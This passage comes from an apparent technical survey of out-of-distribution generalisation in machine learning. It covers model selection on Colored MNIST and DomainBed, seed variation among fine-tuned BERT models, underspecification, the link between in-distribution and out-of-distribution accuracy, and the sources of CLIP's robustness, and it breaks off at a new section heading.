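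Ordinary training did surprisingly well on the other datasets. It reached 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result, and also beat the earlier results on rotated digits and two other collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the gains came from a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures). No method beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way they chose the settings.

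### Why choosing the settings is the same problem

Held-back data from the training environments come from the training distribution, where a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule 75%. Choosing settings by accuracy on these data therefore favours colour, for the same reason that ordinary training does. One of these settings is the penalty weight $\lambda$. Whenever a heavy penalty suppresses colour, validation accuracy falls, and this selection method rejects that network in favour of one with an ineffective penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing settings "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", and recommend that every new method come with a rule for doing it.

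Leaving out a training environment doesn't help on Colored MNIST, though it looks closer to the real task. When the training environments are 80% and 90%, a network that learns colour in one does well in the other, and both methods scored 10.0% in the reversed environment. When they are 80% and 10%, a network that learns colour in one fails in the other, so a network that has learned nothing looks better because it scores 50%. This probably explains why ordinary training fell from 72.7% to 46.0% in the easiest test environment. The problem is worse with only three environments, because setting one aside for testing and leaving out another leaves only one to train on.

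The gap between 30.0% and 65.2% is still evidence in IRM's favour, because both methods had 20 attempts and the same access to test data. Only IRM's attempts included networks that relied mainly on shape. IRM can therefore produce a good network, but we can't tell which of the 20 it is from the training environments.

DomainBed randomly turns photographs grey as a form of data augmentation. Doing the same to Colored MNIST would help a network ignore colour, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used no augmentation on that dataset because the people choosing the alterations already know that colour is the shortcut.

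### Changed correlations and new kinds of picture

Most DomainBed datasets introduce new features between environments, whereas Colored MNIST changes only how colour relates to the label. A sketch of a dog contains lines and textures that don't occur in photographs, but the reversed Colored MNIST environment contains only familiar digits and colours in new proportions. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues call the appearance of new features diversity shift and a change in the link between familiar features and labels correlation shift.

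They define both for the features $z$ that don't determine the label. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, $S$ the set of feature values that occur in only one of them, and $T$ the set that occur in both. The two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\,|\,z)-q(y\,|\,z)|\,dz$$

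Correlation shift and diversity shift both lie between 0 and 1. In a simplified Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The probability of each label given a colour then changes by 0.8, so if both colours are equally common, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is zero. Ye and colleagues estimated the shifts by training a network to tell the two environments apart, and got a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.00. When they coloured the test digits blue instead, they got a correlation shift of 0.00 and a diversity shift of 0.93.

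They then compared ordinary training with 15 other methods. The table shows the results for IRM and how they chose the settings. An "extra environment" is one used for neither training nor testing.

| Dataset | Main shift | Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | Training environments | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Office-Home (objects in four styles) | Diversity | Training environments | 63.3% | 63.0% |
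| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | Diversity | Training environments | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | Extra environment | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | Test environment | 29.9% | 60.2% |
| CelebA (modified) | Correlation | Test environment | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | Correlation | Extra environment | 72.1% | 73.3% |

IRM's large advantage appears only on Colored MNIST. It did worse than ordinary training on CelebA, even though the test environment helped to choose its settings and the main change is of the kind that IRM should handle. A correlation shift is therefore not enough for IRM to help. (The networks in this study, except those for Colored MNIST and NICO, started from ImageNet pretraining, which may be one reason why ordinary training scored so much higher on Camelyon17 than in the rich-feature experiments.)

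Ye and colleagues gave each method one point for every dataset where it scored above ERM's error bar and took one away for every dataset where it scored below. By this measure, no method beat ERM on both groups of datasets. Three methods beat it on diversity shift but did worse than it on correlation shift, and two others did the reverse. Most of these differences are only one or two points, so they are weak evidence about individual methods. They do suggest that averaging over mixed datasets, as DomainBed does, can hide that a method works well on one kind of shift.

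### Selection in work from 2025 and 2026

New methods are still tested on Colored MNIST, but their scores are comparable only if the researchers chose the settings in the same way. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes choosing them on test-environment data as standard for this dataset. For its own comparison and earlier ones, researchers even chose the ranges of settings to search by looking at test performance. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) follows the stricter DomainBed procedure, with 20 combinations of settings, three repetitions and selection on training-environment data. Its method should therefore be compared with DomainBed's 52.0% for ordinary training, while scores obtained with the help of test data should be compared with IRM's 70.2%.

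A small experiment in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) shows how training results can lead to choosing the wrong setting. The method aims to learn features in which a distribution-shift detector finds no change. Its success rates below are for four penalty weights on an artificial two-dimensional task, averaged over five runs.

| Penalty weight | Success in training | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
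| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 500,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The weight with the best training result is 15 points worse in the test than the one with the worst training result.

Leaving out a training environment has had mixed success too. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) used this method to select models trained on coloured digits. Many of the trained models were more than 90% accurate in the test, but this method did not select the most accurate ones.

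Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared the two approaches. The first chose the settings with the highest accuracy on pooled data from the training environments. The second kept the 16 best combinations by that measure, then chose the one with the highest average accuracy minus standard deviation across left-out environments. Zaveri designed the second approach using results on two image datasets, Office-Home and VLCS. Over 14 test environments, it was better by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better in five environments and worse in nine. The results varied considerably between datasets, environments and training runs, and Zaveri does not conclude that the two approaches are equivalent.

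## One hundred copies of BERT: equal test scores, different behaviour on new sentences

The networks in DomainBed differed in their training settings. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, kept the settings fixed and still found large differences out of distribution. They fine-tuned the language model BERT (trained it further) on MultiNLI 100 times, using the same examples and starting from the same published weights each time. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Both depend on the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

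The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 ordinary test pairs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to require an understanding of sentence structure. In some pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the 100 copies. HANS has only two answers, "follows" and "does not follow", so guessing at random would give about 50%.

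A network will get every swap wrong if it answers "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The table shows results for several kinds of pair where this word-overlap shortcut is wrong.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
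| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every run scored at least 93% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. The better runs were therefore distinguishing some sentence structures, not just answering "follows" less often, though none did so reliably. All 100 runs failed on the passive sentences in the last row.

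McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many solutions with equally low loss, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 networks supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the networks that use sentence structure and those that use word overlap lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

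### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same in-distribution performance. All of them pass ordinary validation, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the engineers get.

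Forecasting an epidemic gives a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

and early case counts reveal nothing else about the two numbers. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$, and equally well $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$. But in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 48%. More precise counts from the first weeks would not help to choose between them.

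D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between ID and OOD accuracy. In the original Colored MNIST, the best ID predictor relies on colour, so every well-trained network should fail in a similar way. When a training procedure is underspecified, a predictor that does well on both ID and OOD data may exist, but nothing in the procedure favours it. They therefore look for differences between runs as well as low OOD scores.

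In one experiment, researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table shows mean accuracies, with standard deviations between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
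|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the differences between runs were about 24 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on corrupted ones. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, so the seed's influence depends on the kind of shift. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs still differed on altered pictures.

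D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

Differences between seeds reveal underspecification, but it can also be present when all the seeds behave alike, because simplicity bias can lead every run to the same shortcut. With Shah and colleagues' joined images, every run relied on the digits.

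### Two rules that no ID sample can separate

A simplified version of the sentence task shows why more ID data may not help. Suppose each pair has two yes-or-no features: whether the words overlap, and whether the people have the same roles in both sentences. The intended rule uses roles and the shortcut uses overlap. The two features always agree in the training distribution.

| Words overlap | Roles match | Share of ID data | Overlap rule | Role rule |
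|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | Follows | Follows |
| No | No | 50% | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Yes | No | 0% | Follows | Does not follow |
| No | Yes | 0% | Does not follow | Follows |

These rules agree on every example that can occur in distribution, like the two cow classifiers with swapped weights, so no ID sample can separate them, however large it is. A rule that requires both features and a rule that requires at least one of them fit just as well.

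The ID data can distinguish the two rules if they contain a few examples on which the rules disagree. Suppose 1% of the pairs are like the doctor and the lawyer, with overlapping words and different roles. A random sample of 300 pairs then has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the overlap rule will get it wrong. The role rule is now more accurate, but only by one percentage point. The BERT runs differed by up to 1.2 points on the ordinary test, so other small differences between networks could easily hide this advantage.

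MultiNLI contains some conflicting examples. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the second sentence swaps the two horses. All 100 runs got this example wrong.

Conflicting training examples may also fail to teach a network the intended rule if it memorises them individually, as Sagawa and colleagues describe. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) found evidence of this by slightly altering the training inputs of fully trained networks, which changed their answers far more often on conflicting examples than on others. Kumar used this difference to find the conflicting examples without group labels and give them more weight. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

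A handful of conflicting examples is also a weak basis for choosing a model, as Delzer and Bender found with two validation images per rare group. If 20 models each have a 30% chance of getting any such image right, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one model gets both right is 85%.

### Models with higher ID accuracy often do better out of distribution

Across many kinds of models, however, ID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy and fitted a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, after both accuracies are rescaled.

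| Training data | OOD test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

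Models were usually less accurate out of distribution than in distribution, but they ranked in nearly the same order on both. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies, but they still fell on the same line when plotted against each other.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

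$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, an ID accuracy of 90% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 82%, and 99% corresponds to 95%. The random movement matters little when $d$ is large, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the one that the classifier uses.

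The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the trained model. A test that reverses a shortcut changes the feature the model learned to use, so the theory gives no reason to expect a rising line.

The line also fails in some of Miller and colleagues' own tests. On the tissue images in Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The differences remained large after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

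For shifts like those in the table, it is sensible to choose the model with the higher ID accuracy, especially when the difference is large. ID accuracy is much less useful for choosing among seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs in which the smaller standard BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the ID test set, so most of their advantage on the validation set was luck, even without a change of distribution.

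### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

Colored MNIST shows how the relation can reverse. Suppose a network gives the shared answer when shape and colour agree, and follows colour in a share $s$ of the conflicting pictures. From the shares of the four kinds of picture,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 75\% + 10\%\cdot s \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 75\% - 65\%\cdot s$$

Each point of ID accuracy gained by following colour therefore costs 6.5 points in the reversed environment.

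In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such trade-offs in commonly used datasets. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained each network's last layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, but the pattern became clearer when they trained sets of last layers to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research abstracts from different years.

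The choice of models can hide a trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In a hypothetical case, longer training takes one network from 97% ID and 80% OOD accuracy to 98% and 75%, and another from 97% and 65% to 98% and 60%. If a study includes only the final versions, the two models have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracies, which looks like underspecification. Teney and colleagues reproduced this effect by keeping only the models trained for ten passes and plotting all the pretraining seeds together.

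Discarding models with less than the best ID accuracy can also remove the models that do best out of distribution. Choosing settings by ID accuracy in DomainBed carries the same risk. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions. They don't claim that inverse relations between ID and out-of-distribution accuracy are common, and say it is difficult to estimate how often they occur.

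*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular out-of-distribution tests lack the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. If so, a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on such a test is poor evidence that models don't rely on shortcuts.

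An average over a whole OOD test can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. They checked the result on models not used to choose the subset. But the method looks for negative correlations, so it can't show how often a hospital would see such a mix of patients. The largest subset with a clear negative correlation ranged from 6% of the pictures in PACS to about three-quarters of the X-rays.

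### Seeds and OOD scores in newer language models

McCoy and colleagues suspected that runs would differ even more if BERT's pretraining were repeated too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested the effect of pretraining seeds on 278 small transformers. They pretrained the networks on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each one to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the OOD test mixed the two groups.

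The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and the median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.51, though some networks that failed the OOD test did as well in distribution as those that passed it.

Yang and Park then trained two weak networks to imitate a strong one on ordinary pretraining text. Matching the strong network's predictions left their OOD accuracy after fine-tuning at about 7%, while matching its internal representation raised it to 28% and 27%. Two networks can therefore make very similar predictions on familiar data and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning. Copying internal representations also improved OOD accuracy in Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, but only when the representations came from the deep layers.

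Larger models may differ less between seeds in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' next-word predictions became more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' predictions did not. The study measured how similar the predictions were, so it doesn't show that the models also agree on OOD tests or that their shared answers are right.

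Success on one OOD test doesn't guarantee success on another either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 sentence pairs and tested them on seven other datasets. The largest OLMo2 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 98.0% in distribution after training on SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI, but 66.7% on HANS. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MultiNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, another OOD test, where guessing gives 50%. After accounting for ID accuracy, Boglioni and colleagues found that doing better on one OOD test could go with doing better or worse on another, depending on the model.

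## CLIP: what broad pretraining data changes

D'Amour and colleagues compared two image classifiers, and the one pretrained on about 300 million pictures did better on every test. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It did far better on sketches and unusual photographs than networks trained on ImageNet alone. Researchers have since disagreed about whether CLIP had learned to generalise out of distribution or its training data already included such pictures.

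### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, so that a program can compute how similar the two lists are. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task: given a picture, pick out its own caption from 32,768 randomly sampled texts. The loss for a picture $x$ with caption $t$ is

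$$-\ln \frac{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x,t_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity, the $t_j$ are the candidate texts and $\tau$ is a scale that training adjusts. This is the usual cross-entropy, with captions in place of labels.

To tell dogs from cats, CLIP compares the picture with the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and outputs the label of the more similar text. The text network's outputs for the class names serve as the last layer of a classifier, so CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without training on any ImageNet labels. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

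In 2021, OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New collection made in a similar way (ImageNetV2) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
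| Objects in unusual poses and settings (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because the makers of ImageNet-A chose the pictures for defeating a network very similar to the ResNet-101.

OpenAI suspected that ordinary networks get inflated benchmark scores because they are trained specifically for those benchmarks. To test this, its researchers fitted a new last layer to CLIP's features using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 2.8 points on sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on renditions. The features had not changed, so the new layer had gained accuracy from regularities that hold mainly in ImageNet-like photographs. The researchers could not say whether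 these were shortcuts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that training the whole network further on ImageNet also makes CLIP less robust, though it keeps some of its advantage.

### Data, captions or training method

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the differences separately. Since models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, they measured effective robustness:

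$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained network with the same ID accuracy. If the ResNet-101 in the table is typical of such networks, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is about 35 points.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text as captions, as in CLIP, and another with class labels instead. Both had about the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet networks, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption training from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

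They then kept a broader set of pictures and removed most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the OOD tests. They also pretrained a network on the same photographs without captions, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This second network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

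By elimination, the main cause of CLIP's robustness is its training distribution. The wording of the class descriptions didn't account for the robustness, and neither did the contrastive loss, which rewards matching images with their captions. The size of the training set can't explain it either, because changing the amount of data only moves a model along the line that Miller and colleagues found. The experiments don't show which property of the distribution matters, and web images might help simply because they include sketches and cartoons.

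### Pictures that were no longer out of distribution

ImageNet-Sketch is an out-of-distribution test for a network trained on photographs, but not necessarily for one trained on images from the web, which can include sketches. CLIP did badly on MNIST's handwritten digits, which were rare in its training data. OpenAI reports 88% zero-shot accuracy, compared with 99.75% for people.

OpenAI did not publish its training pictures, so later researchers trained their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they removed every training picture that resembled it more closely than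 any ImageNet training picture did, which removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures in total. A CLIP model retrained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained network with similar ID accuracy would score about 14%, so close matches explained only about 5 of the 36 points of CLIP's advantage.

That procedure removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove all sketches. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 6.4% of the data that remained after the 2023 removal, or more than 11 million pictures. The researchers then trained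 CLIP models on sets of 57 million pictures each and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A model trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets between 4 million and 57 million pictures, so collecting more photographs would probably not remove it. The sorting classifier was correct for 98% of the pictures it labelled as photographs, so about a million non-photographs may have remained in the training data, and the true OOD accuracy could be slightly below 17.8%.

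This result supports the view that CLIP did well on sketches and renditions largely because its training data included such images. Some learning did carry over from photographs, since a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The evidence is different for unusual poses. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of pictures. In the 2023 experiment, removing the 266,000 training pictures most similar to ObjectNet lowered accuracy on ObjectNet only from 44.0% to 43.7%. But neither study removed all photographs of objects in unusual poses, so such poses may have been in distribution too.

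Broad pretraining is still a practical remedy, because including sketches in the training data helps users who need a model to recognise them. It offers less protection against changes that the data don't cover. Sketches differ from photographs mainly by what Ye and colleagues call diversity shift, so success on sketches is weak evidence of whether a model relies on shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in CLIP

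ImageNet's variants were built around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and CLIP may have different weaknesses. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 to look for these. The dataset shows 45 kinds of animal, either in their typical habitat or against an unusual background. CLIP models recognised the animals reasonably well in their typical habitat but much less well against unusual backgrounds. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background.

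Later work disputes how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found gaps of more than 5% for all the CLIP models it tested. For two of the models, the gaps were still about 10% and 6% after applying OCCAM, which uses masks to separate an object from its background, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species.

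Pasted pictures avoid this problem because the same bird can appear on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land in the Waterbirds dataset. So CLIP does use backgrounds, even if CounterAnimal overstates how much.

Captions can also introduce shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 cases in which CLIP responded strongly to the wrong thing, including ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and writing inside the picture. CLIP resisted misleading visual correlations better than linear classifiers did, but coped much worse with ambiguous words and writing. A plausible reason is that words visible in a web picture often also appear in its caption, so reading them helps in training. Larger CLIP models did better on these tests. *Benchmarking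 Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet networks, except under natural changes such as new settings and styles.

### A student that copies a robust teacher

If CLIP's advantage lies in its features, another network might acquire it by copying them. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a randomly initialised student network, with the same architecture as a pretrained teacher such as CLIP, to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of each ID training image. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations.

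The students nearly matched their teachers in distribution, but on five OOD variants of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did even worse on wildlife-camera pictures and on DomainNet, which includes sketches and paintings. Copying good representations helped, as it did in Yang and Park's experiment with small transformers, but it did not make the students as robust as their teachers.

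Zhang and colleagues propose a cause that doesn't involve shortcuts. In their model, the intended features determine the label, and the background features are independent of it. A two-layer network still learns both because its hidden units are ReLUs. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and it doesn't learn from examples for which it outputs zero.

In a small version, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the intended feature equals $y$, and a background feature is 0.5 for both labels. While the loss is still positive, each example changes the weights of a unit that favours +1 in proportion to $y$ times the input. An example of each label contributes

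$$(+1)\cdot(1,\ 0.5) = (1,\ 0.5) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-1)\cdot(-1,\ 0.5) = (1,\ -0.5)$$

In a linear unit, the background contributions from the two classes cancel, so only the weight on the intended feature grows. A ReLU unit that responds only to examples labelled +1 receives only their contribution, so its background weight grows too. The paper calls this feature contamination.

With three such background features, the unit's weights grow towards the proportions 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and its response to a +1 example is $1 + 3 \times 0.25 = 1.75$. If a new environment changes the background values to −0.5, the response falls to 0.25. If they change to −1, the weighted input is −0.5 and the unit outputs zero, even though the intended feature is still present. Balancing the groups would not prevent this, because the background was never correlated with the label.

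Zhang and colleagues prove that in their two-layer network the ID loss becomes very small while the OOD loss stays substantial, and that a linear network avoids the contamination. Their evidence for deep networks is less conclusive. When they added red borders to CIFAR-10 pictures regardless of class, the features a ResNet learned visibly changed colour. They conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps the background features but represents them more linearly, which would limit the damage.

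The students' results may have a simpler explanation: the teacher had seen sketches in pretraining, while the students learned only from ID pictures. The paper dismisses it because CLIP stayed robust in the 2023 removal experiment, but the 2024 experiment, which removed renditions much more thoroughly, undermines that argument. Feature contamination may well occur in real networks, but it is unknown how much of the students' OOD failure it explains.

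### Easy questions, repeated and altered

Current models that handle both text and pictures are far more capable than CLIP. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout.

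The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This measure requires 16 correct answers, so if each had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions.

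These results are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The variants aren't designed so that a known shortcut and the intended feature lead to different answers, and the study doesn't establish which questions were out of distribution for each model. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

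Many of the errors may be unrelated to shortcuts. Mistakes in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A model that can't distinguish overlapping keys will miscount them whether or not it relies on a shortcut. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

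The error closest to a shortcut occurs when a model gives the usual answer to a familiar riddle in which a crucial detail has changed. The familiar wording suggests one answer and the changed detail another, as in a conflicting example. An AI judge put 8% of wrong answers, or about 0.8% of all answers in the study, in a category that covers both this error and accepting false premises.

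## Language models trained on confounded data

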